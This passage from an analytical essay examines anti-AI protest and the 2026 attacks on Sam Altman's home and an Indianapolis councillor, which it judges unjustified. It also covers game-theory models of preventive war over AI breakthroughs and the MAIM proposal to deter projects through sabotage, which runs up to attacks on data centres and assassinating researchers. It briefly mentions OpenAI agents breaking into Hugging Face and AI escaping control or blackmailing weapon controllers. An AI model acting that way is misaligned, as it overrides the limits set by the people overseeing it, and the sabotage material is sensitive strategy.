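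Yoon prepared badly, and a more competent plotter might have succeeded even with human soldiers. Still, his failure strongly supports keeping humans in the forces that could surround a parliament. In terms of the timing model, their presence made late resistance likely enough to work that South Koreans did not need to attack Yoon before he attempted a takeover.

### Protest against AI

Protest against AI is recent and still fairly small. PauseAI, an international group that wants to pause development of the most advanced systems, began in 2023. In February 2026 it joined a newer British group, Pull the Plug, in a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported that attendance peaked at about 300. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

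The movement grew quickly that autumn. According to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished, PauseAI had groups in 17 countries by October. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, volunteer sign-ups rose to about 100 a week, and they reached 681 in the week when Coxon left Anthropic. Pull the Plug, which had about 300 members, called a national march in London for 5 December.

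Pull The Plug describes itself as non-violent in *About Us* and asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI. This demand responds to the concern that activists lack the standing to decide for the public, since the public would make the decisions. The group also disrupts events, such as a London dinner with a speaker from Nvidia. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, considers such direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray their critics as criminals.

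Fournes may be too pessimistic about peaceful disruption. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Pull the Plug could therefore help PauseAI even while turning people against itself. But the survey measured attitudes soon after one week of protests, so it provides little evidence about whether disruption changes policy.

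Local opposition to data centres has had clearer effects than either group. The research firm Data Center Watch counted hundreds of opposition groups in 42 US states by the end of 2025, according to the Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports that New York then adopted the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums in June (Abrams, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, 2026).

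Estimates of the investment affected by opposition to data centers are large but imprecise. Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, of which $18 billion was blocked. The editor's introduction to Boguslaw's *Kein Wunder*, a German version of a WIRED investigation, puts the value of projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion, without naming a source. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) estimated that $130 billion of investment was at risk in mid-August. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a company that loses one site may build at another, so these figures don't measure how much computing power AI companies lost.

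Most of these groups worry about electricity bills, water and noise rather than a takeover. Their success shows that ordinary people can still lawfully obstruct some of the richest companies in the world. But obstructing construction is a crude way to restrain the project leader, because a moratorium on new data centres would leave hers running and might even protect her lead by preventing competitors from building their own. Residents could restrain her more by making outside audits a condition of planning permission, though a town council would struggle to enforce them.

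### The attacks of 2026

Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note objecting to data centres. According to Exame (2026), Gibson had publicly supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days earlier. Police had not announced an arrest by late October.

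On 10 April somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at the company's headquarters soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). State prosecutors allege that he tried to murder both Altman and a security guard (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026).

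He has pleaded not guilty to the federal charges and to eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. His parents and lawyer say he was having a mental health crisis, according to SFist (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying in June to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have helped him. A judge set a date for a preliminary hearing in July.

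In mid-September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and painted graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. They also damaged the premises of a nearby technology company. Police said about ten people seemed to have taken part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

Destruction of property has been more common than attacks on people. Exame reports that by early September vandals had destroyed more than 240 AI-equipped number-plate cameras made by the American company Flock Safety. The Guardian report says that far-left or anarchist groups protesting about AI and the climate have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany.

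### Could any of these attacks be justified?

Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege about the attack on Altman's home, it would be hard to argue that he was liable to be killed, and the security guard plainly was not. Altman had no known plan to seize power, and the Miami Herald reports that the writings investigators found were about human extinction, which is a different danger from a takeover by people. Nobody is liable to a harm that would avert nothing, and killing Altman would not have stopped the development of dangerous AI, because OpenAI has other managers and several strong competitors. This would be true even if he were like McMahan's careful driver, who becomes liable by choosing to run a small risk with other people's lives.

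Gibson's case is even clearer. People who take the wrong side in a planning dispute still have a right not to be shot, and his son had not taken a side. The Montreal vandals broke windows and hurt nobody, so their actions need much less justification. However, they targeted an institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about the dangers of advanced AI.

None of the attacks was necessary either. Opponents of the Indianapolis data centre could challenge the zoning decision in court or campaign against Gibson at the next election, and New York's moratorium shows that voters could achieve far more than cancelling one project. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably complain that Congress has done little, and might add that these measures do nothing about the most dangerous models. But that would justify force only if force would work better than further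 lawful pressure, and nobody has shown how these attacks would.

Evidence from the United States in the 1960s suggests that violence can do the opposite of what its supporters want. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests and found that counties near nonviolent ones moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Using rainfall, which affects whether people gather outdoors but not what they believe, he estimated that violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, enough to change the result of that year's presidential election. By contrast, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019) that voters near the 1992 Los Angeles riot became more willing to fund public schools. But riots over a widely known injustice are not very similar to a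 lone attack on someone's home, from which the public may learn more about the attacker than about his cause.

The attackers also risked harm out of proportion to anything they could achieve. A fire at a house or 13 bullets through a front door could have killed several people, and it was partly luck that nobody died. The attack on Gibson's house might at most have frightened other councillors out of supporting data centres. Even that would have harmed the public, because people need to know that their representatives vote on a proposal's merits and not out of fear.

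The attackers also had no standing to act for anyone else. Tens of thousands of people may share their fears, but only a handful responded with violence, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Even the people most likely to agree with them about the danger rejected the violence. The Soufan Center reports that the man accused of attacking Altman had previously joined a group that wants to pause AI, and that the group and many similar organisations distanced themselves from the attack.

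### How analysts, police and companies responded

McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, examined the two April attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to Exame's summary, McCabe found that both attacks fit the study's definition of terrorism, but found no link between them and no organised campaign. Protest movements against nuclear technology stayed mostly peaceful during the Cold War, so violence is not inevitable. McCabe is more worried that people will conclude that peaceful methods cannot work. After South African police killed protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress, some of the party's members gave up on peaceful politics and founded an armed wing in 1961.

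Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, raises a different concern in the *CTC Sentinel*, a journal published at West Point. According to the Soufan Center's account of his study, AI spreads responsibility for harmful decisions across so many people that nobody clearly made them. He expects attackers to move from executives, who can pay for guards, to unprotected local officials who approve data centres. The target of the Indianapolis shooting fits his description of the likely victims, but the shooting happened before the San Francisco attack, so it can't have been a response to better security around Altman.

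Both analyses suggest that governments can reduce violence by giving opponents a fair hearing. American security agencies have started watching for what some of them call "anti-tech extremism". Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* describes leaked reports in which federal and local agencies discuss possible attacks on data centres. A lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, objected that agencies have a long history of treating strong opinions as a sign of coming violence. Boguslaw writes that WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of such reports, and that they group together a worryingly broad range of people and activities.

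Police have good reason to investigate someone who threatens to shoot a councillor. But the Soufan Center found in its July report that explicit, credible threats made up only a fraction of the online opposition it monitored, so an agency that watches everyone who dislikes data centres will mostly watch peaceful people. Abrams recommends looking for signs of violent intent rather than unpopular opinions, and responding to the public's complaints through ordinary politics. This also seems more likely to work, because a resident whom police remove from a council meeting for criticising a data centre has less reason to believe in peaceful methods. WIRED reported that police had removed or arrested such critics in six states, in one case before the person had spoken.

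Protesters have faced stiffer penalties as well. In August a court jailed Wynd Kaufmyn for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. The Guardian reports that she is believed to be the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. People who practise civil disobedience usually accept some punishment, but it would be a mistake to treat someone who blocks a door as a milder version of someone who throws a petrol bomb.

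*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists and listed activism as a "global threat". After the attack on Altman's home, AI companies have a legitimate interest in knowing who might attack their staff. But a company head who wanted to escape outside control could also use such a system to learn who was organising against her, whom they talked to and when they planned to strike. An outside auditor could reasonably ask whether the system covers only people who threaten violence, and who inside the company can search it.

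## Why a coming shift in power can lead states to strike first

Protesters can delay an AI project and employees can refuse to work on it, but a foreign government could bomb it. The government might attack even if the project leader's country had never threatened it, because it expected to be far weaker once her systems were running. Political scientists have studied this motive for war for decades, and their work helps explain when fear of an AI breakthrough could lead to an attack.

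### Promises that a rising state cannot make

War is wasteful, so two states that would fight over a province and then divide it would both do better to agree on the division beforehand. The political scientist James Fearon asked in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to exaggerate that strength. Better information could prevent a war of that kind.

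A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Because of this commitment problem, its declining rival may prefer to fight now, even if both sides know exactly how strong each will be. Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger is greatest when power shifts far and fast. A rising state can compensate its rival for a slow decline by conceding a little more each year, but everything it can concede today may not be enough to compensate for a sudden collapse.

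Some German generals reasoned like this before the First World War. The foreign secretary later said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war.

The project leader has the same problem at home. She may promise parliament that she will give up control of the army's robots next year, but by then nobody could make her.

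### A worked example

Suppose states A and B share a prize in each period, such as influence over a region, and A expects an AI breakthrough before the next period. Both know the following:

- The prize is worth 1 in each period.
- If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of it.
- B would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.05 after A's breakthrough.
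- There are n more periods after this one, and both states care about them as much as about the present.

If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 0.8 per period, so its expected payoff is 0.4 per period. Over the present period and the next n, fighting is worth 0.4(n + 1).

If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it today is the entire prize, which is worth 1. After the breakthrough, B could expect only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 per period from fighting, so A would have no reason to give it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.04n to B.

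With one later period, peace is worth up to 1.04 to B and war is worth 0.8, so A can offer B enough to prevent a war. With two later periods, peace is worth at most 1.08 and war is worth 1.2, so B fights. The breakthrough reduces B's payoff by 0.36 in every later period, and the most A can offer today is 0.6 more than B would get by fighting. That is enough to make up for one period of losses but not for two, which total 0.72.

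Both states would do better to split the prize equally in every period than to fight this war. With two later periods, each would get 1.5 from the split, compared with an expected 1.2 from fighting. B turns down the split because A could ignore it after the breakthrough. A's government may intend to keep its word, but it cannot bind later governments.

If the breakthrough has only a 30 percent chance of happening, and B's share otherwise stays at 0.4, B can expect 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.292 in each later period. With two later periods, peace is worth up to about 1.58 to B, compared with 1.2 for war, so B keeps the peace.

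B acts on how likely it believes the breakthrough is, even if that belief is wrong. An adviser who wrongly convinced B's leaders that the breakthrough was certain could cause a war over a machine that would never have worked.

A could also have a reason to attack after its breakthrough, if B were about to catch up. Fighting at once would be worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 a period to A, compared with 0.4 after B had caught up. By waiting, A would lose 0.36 a period, the same as B in the earlier case, but A is harder to buy off because B can offer it at most 0.24 more today than it could get by fighting. The table shows how likely each state must think the coming shift is before it prefers war.

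| Later periods (n) | B, before A's breakthrough | A, before B catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 67% |
| 2 | 83% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 17% | 7% |

The percentages fall because a permanent loss adds up over time. With enough later periods, even a tiny chance of a breakthrough would favour war. The timing model had the same flaw when L was almost unlimited. Real leaders care less about the distant future, and few would start a war over an advantage that might matter in thirty years. They would also be less willing to start a more destructive war. If war destroyed four-fifths of the prize, as a nuclear war might, B would keep the peace even if the breakthrough were certain, unless more than ten periods remained.

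Another weakness of the example is that the breakthrough just happens to A, whereas in reality A chooses to pursue it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in "Known Unknowns" (2014) that this makes a large difference. If B can see what A is building and would attack before A finished, A does better not to build it, and there is no war. The risk of war arises when B can't see clearly and has to act on suspicion, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

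AI projects are only partly visible to outsiders. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but can't show how capable the models inside are. A could reduce B's suspicion by accepting outside inspection, but it would have to do so while B could still enforce the agreement.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

RAND, an American think tank that works largely for the US government, has applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and used it to analyse three scenarios. They concluded that the absolute probability of war is low, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly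 on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

The variables that matter most seem to be leaders' expectations. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND researchers found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe four things about AGI:

- It will cause explosive economic growth.
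- It will give its owner a decisive military advantage.
- The change will be rapid.
- The first state to get it will keep its lead.

In the worked example, A's growth and military advantage would increase B's loss in each period. Rapid change would leave A less time to compensate B, and a lasting lead would prolong B's losses. A government that doubted even one of these developments would have a weaker motive to attack.

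The worked example also suggests that a monopolist might be more dangerous than a state that is falling behind, because it has more to protect and its rivals have little left to offer it. Once it had a monopoly, its leaders would also know that the technology worked, whereas a government attacking earlier would be acting on a forecast.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this conclusion mixed support. Israel, which most experts believe has the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964 without interference. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, so the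 harm states expected from a war may explain their decisions better than the wish to keep a monopoly.

Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, examines the decision to attack in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He points out that leaders with a motive to attack must also decide that force would solve their problem, with consequences they could accept. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then copy the results, in which case it would much rather spy on their laboratories than destroy them. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control AGI that a private company had built. That doubt would reassure them less if they thought the company's head could use the AGI herself.

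If attacks depend so much on beliefs, people who warn governments about powerful AI could make an attack more likely. Import AI describes this as a trap. Officials who hear that AI will change the world may prepare sensibly, or they may decide that they must stop a rival by any means. Telling them little means hoping that powerful AI will bring stability when it arrives. Silence seems the worse choice, because officials would still hear about AI from companies with a reason to exaggerate what it can do. But anyone who briefs officials on the dangers should be equally clear about how uncertain it is that AI would give a state a decisive advantage.

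### What if the advantage would be decisive?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach a gloomier conclusion from stronger assumptions. They consider the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence because the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. They assume for the sake of argument that it would, and that governments understand this and care mainly about survival. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and attacking the project could be a rational response.

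They think a state could avoid a serious risk of war during such a race in only three situations:

- Its rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is. But the argument for racing assumes that they do.
- It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible for something so large.
- Its rivals believe they can win. But they would believe this only in a close race, which the state might lose.

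A rival would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, because if it could still deter the United States afterwards, the advantage wouldn't be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the rival as losing the race. They therefore expect a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear weapons. The rival might hope that the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war and would limit its response. (A standing threat of sabotage might even deter such projects, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose.)

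This is the most worrying part of their argument, because a state needs less fear to justify a limited attack than a larger one. But a limited attack still has to achieve something. If it delayed the American project by six months and started a war, it would not be worth it for the rival unless the rival could use those months to catch up. The rival would also have to be fairly confident that the breakthrough was coming, as the example with a 30 percent chance shows.

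Fearon disputes the assumption about military advantage in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI is unlikely to end the ability of nuclear states to destroy each other's cities. This is consistent with his 1995 article, because a commitment problem leads to war only if the shift in power is large enough. If the breakthrough in the worked example reduced B's chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.4, A could make large enough concessions to keep the peace for up to seven later periods.

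Some of Fearon's reasons are the difficulties any attacker would face in tracking submarines and intercepting missiles. Others are limits that apply to any intelligence, however great. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route, no AI can know the route before the order goes out. An AI also couldn't reliably predict whether a disarming attack would work, because nobody could rehearse one.

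A threatened state could also change how it delivers its weapons. Fearon suggests that it might smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. It could also move its submarines to an inland lake, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China. These measures might preserve deterrence, but hiding a bomb in a foreign city seems very dangerous.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He thinks a conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. A state that got AGI first might therefore win a dispute over a remote island but still be unable to conquer its rival.

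He grants that his argument would fail against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. But he replies that if we may imagine AI having any power, racing to build it makes no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. This is a good reply to people who want their country to win the race, but it would not reassure a government that expected its rival to win.

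Other writers share some of Fearon's doubts. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers difficult. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons why China might not expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. But it also notes that if AI took months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice and respond. That response could be better defences or an attack.

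Fearon seems to have the stronger argument about military facts, at least for states with well-protected nuclear weapons. His reasoning is much less reassuring for most states, which have no nuclear weapons. He also concedes that AI could lead to costly arms races and that, in a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns elsewhere in the collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it merely believed that a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Katzke and Futerman could therefore be right about the danger of war even if Fearon is right that no decisive advantage is coming.

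Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage objects that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Competition also gives them reasons to hide what they are doing, so a race that is both fast and open may be hard to achieve.

### RAND's models and exercises

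Several other RAND studies examine how expectations about AGI affect what states do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by taking fewer precautions. Exactly one will get there first, and each chooses without knowing the other's choice. If both think the advantage of being first outweighs the risk of hurrying, they are likely to race. If they think the risk is greater, they may still race for fear of being left behind, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

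The countries in the model by Abraham and colleagues can race but cannot attack each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by competing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this one, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

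Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because players who will meet again can usually punish cheating. Perhaps the threat of punishment doesn't deter a player who expects to win the whole contest with one breakthrough. The outlook improves when Root includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI or systems that don't do what their makers intend. These could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

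These models cannot show how likely a real war is, because their results follow from the payoffs and choices the researchers gave the players. They are more useful for finding which assumptions matter. Both suggest that two governments could end up in a harmful competition even if neither wanted one, and that a shared understanding of the risks would help.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) also describes RAND exercises in which participants discussed how the United States should respond to a fictional AI emergency, with one person playing the national security adviser. Participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the RAND framework, but it is weak evidence of what presidents would do. The participants did not face the consequences of a real war, and those who already favoured aggressive policies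 may have been more inclined to see an advantage in reaching AGI first.

The leading state might also be tempted to attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) urges American policymakers to rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to act. But CNAS says that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. AGI also might not arrive at a clear moment that others could observe, so officials could attack too early or too late without knowing it. CNAS adds that AGI is becoming more important to Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley. The United States might therefore risk a war to stop China from reaching a goal that China was pursuing only half-heartedly.

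In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the mere expectation of an overwhelming and lasting lead is dangerous. They want the American AI industry to become so resilient that an attack would barely slow it, which would leave a rival little to gain from attacking. They hope this would have a similar effect to Cold War missiles that could survive a first strike, which gave both superpowers less reason to rush to attack.

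Spreading data centres across several regions and keeping spare capacity would threaten nobody directly and wouldn't require a rival to trust American promises. But a rival that expected these defences to make the project unstoppable might attack before they were finished. These defences would be safer if the United States also gave rivals some reason to believe they could tolerate the project's success.

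### Explaining an attack without justifying it

A commitment problem can explain why a government attacks without justifying the attack. In the worked example, B fights because war is worth 1.2 to it and peace at most 1.08. Those numbers would be the same whether B were a democracy trying to avoid conquest or a dictatorship trying to keep a colony. They also leave out everyone else, though the fifth of the prize that war destroys could include the homes and lives of people in countries that had no part in the dispute.

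The example also doesn't show that anyone in A is liable to attack. A may want peace and still be unable to prove that its next government will. It would be strange if people lost their right not to be bombed because their government could not bind its successors. McMahan holds that people must do something to lose that right, and Walzer denied that a neighbour's growing power is enough reason for war. Similarly, Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not.

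As with the project leader, the case against A's leaders would be stronger if they had refused reasonable inspections or broken an agreement. Brundage proposes that governments first agree on standards for AI safety and security. Other states could then threaten a country that broke those standards and created a clear and imminent danger, and they would be responding to something it had done. They would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, and the standards would need to apply to their own projects too.

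The difference between explaining an attack and justifying it is especially important when the attacker is already ahead. In the table, A has a stronger motive to protect its monopoly than B has to prevent one. But if A attacked a rival that was about to catch up, it would remove one of the last checks on its own power. A would probably claim to be saving the world from a dangerous competitor, and B could make the same claim about attacking A.

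The project leader's own citizens have a further reason to be wary of foreign help. A rival government might attack her data centres to protect its position, and the attack might kill some of the engineers who were trying to stop her. It might also accept a deal in which she left its territory alone and shared some of the profits. The deal could solve the commitment problem between the two states if she could be held to it, but her citizens would be no more able to remove her than before.

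## Sabotage of a rival's AI project as a deterrent

A foreign government might not have to attack an AI project's data centres if the project's leader expected an attack, because she might slow down or accept inspectors first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy for governments based on this idea, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he took charge of AI at Meta. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world by building superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

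### The argument step by step

In an analysis for the think tank IAPS, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as its rival:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

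Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, support the first claim by describing an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They think this could turn a small lead into an enormous one, and that no American promise about how to use that lead could reassure rivals. If the Americans lost control of the system, it might threaten everybody, including their allies. Delaney thinks the first claim is about 70 percent likely to be true. He sees nuclear deterrence as one obstacle, and notes that influential people in China seem less convinced than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

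The second claim requires China to have a motive and the means. The motive would be the government's own survival, and few things matter more to a government. On the means, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Delaney gives this claim a probability of only 60 percent, because physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects would be a radical break with how states behave now.

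He also gives the third claim a 60 percent probability. American voters would probably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate China, and China might offer to slow its own work in return. But American politicians might see giving in as weak.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by his definition the second claim already includes a six-month delay, and the first two claims together have a probability of 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that China attacks and the United States then backs down. It also leaves out the possibility that a threat deters before anyone attacks.

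The proposed ladder of responses starts with spying and goes on to covert interference, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Delaney's version also includes higher steps, up to assassinating researchers and using nuclear weapons, though he thinks China would be much less likely to take the higher steps. Starting with the lower steps lets a state show how worried it is while both sides can still negotiate.

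Delaney distinguishes predicting MAIM from recommending it, since states may threaten each other's projects whether or not they should. Hendrycks and Khoja say that complaints about MAIM are often really about the race to superintelligence, which would create the same tensions anyway. This is a fair reply, but recommending sabotage could still make it more common. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that governments now treat training an AI system as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they grasp the danger. If the norm against such attacks weakens for superintelligence, it might not hold for later technologies that people fear.

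### Seeing the danger and drawing a line

Early-warning systems can detect incoming nuclear missiles, but no equivalent exists for superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard it would be for rivals to observe each other's progress reliably. Wildeford and Delaney add that even if a project were conducted openly, a rival might misjudge how dangerous its systems were. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

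Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but think it would be dangerous in any race. They want states to supplement their existing spying on rivals' technology with verification, such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They think states will accept such intrusions only under the pressure of deterrence. If so, the threat of sabotage has to come before the inspections that would make it reliable, and a MAIM regime would be most prone to mistakes in its early years.

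It is also unclear what a state would have to do to provoke an attack. A nuclear detonation is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, since a rival that tolerated the last small step has no obvious reason to attack over the next one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they do have a red line, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this stage could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections, and that inspections would let states enforce earlier red lines if necessary.

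The larger difficulty may be that companies are heading for this line as part of their ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that most frontier companies plan to automate AI research. Wang, who helped draw the line, has since said at Meta that forthcoming models could do it. People will probably hand over research one task at a time, and a foreign government would have to work out when the research no longer depended on them.

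The paper also says that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how bad, and nobody has taken down the power grid. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also sees a drawback to precision, because an opponent who knows exactly where a line is can safely go right up to it. But everyone would notice a national blackout, and vagueness works less well when the forbidden act is gradual and invisible, because the two sides may disagree about whether it has happened.

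### Hiding, hitting back and hurrying

A state that feared sabotage could spread its computing across many sites, put it underground, or rebuild what it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take so much time and money that the state could hardly keep up in the race. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, claims in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Both sides could be right, since interfering with a few important training runs is much easier than destroying a whole industry.

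Protecting AI projects from sabotage could also make the remaining options worse. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. A worried government would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

The target might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. But this does not address the critics' worry that fear of American retaliation would stop China from attacking, which would make its threat empty. Anonymous sabotage would reduce that fear, but the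 Americans might then blame the wrong country, and they would not know whose demands to meet to make it stop.

The last of these objections is that the threat of sabotage might speed up the race. Mazarr had made this objection earlier, with Iskander Rehman and Mueller, in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nobody can carry out the threat against a state that has already finished first, so each state has a reason to hurry. Giving up a project also leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well try.

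A small model illustrates this second point. Suppose finishing the project is worth G to a state, a rival will disable it with probability q, and the attack would do harm D beyond the loss of the project. The expected value of racing is then (1 − q)G − qD. If stopping is worth nothing, the threat deters only when q is greater than G/(G + D). When D is zero, that fraction is 1, so only certain sabotage would deter.

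If the rival also offers a joint slowdown worth S to the leading state, that state is deterred only if racing is worth less than S, so q must exceed (G − S)/(G + D). The table shows how likely successful sabotage must be to deter a state that values finishing at 100.

| Further harm from the attack (D) | The state would have to stop alone | The rival offers a slowdown worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
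| 50 | 67% | 40% |

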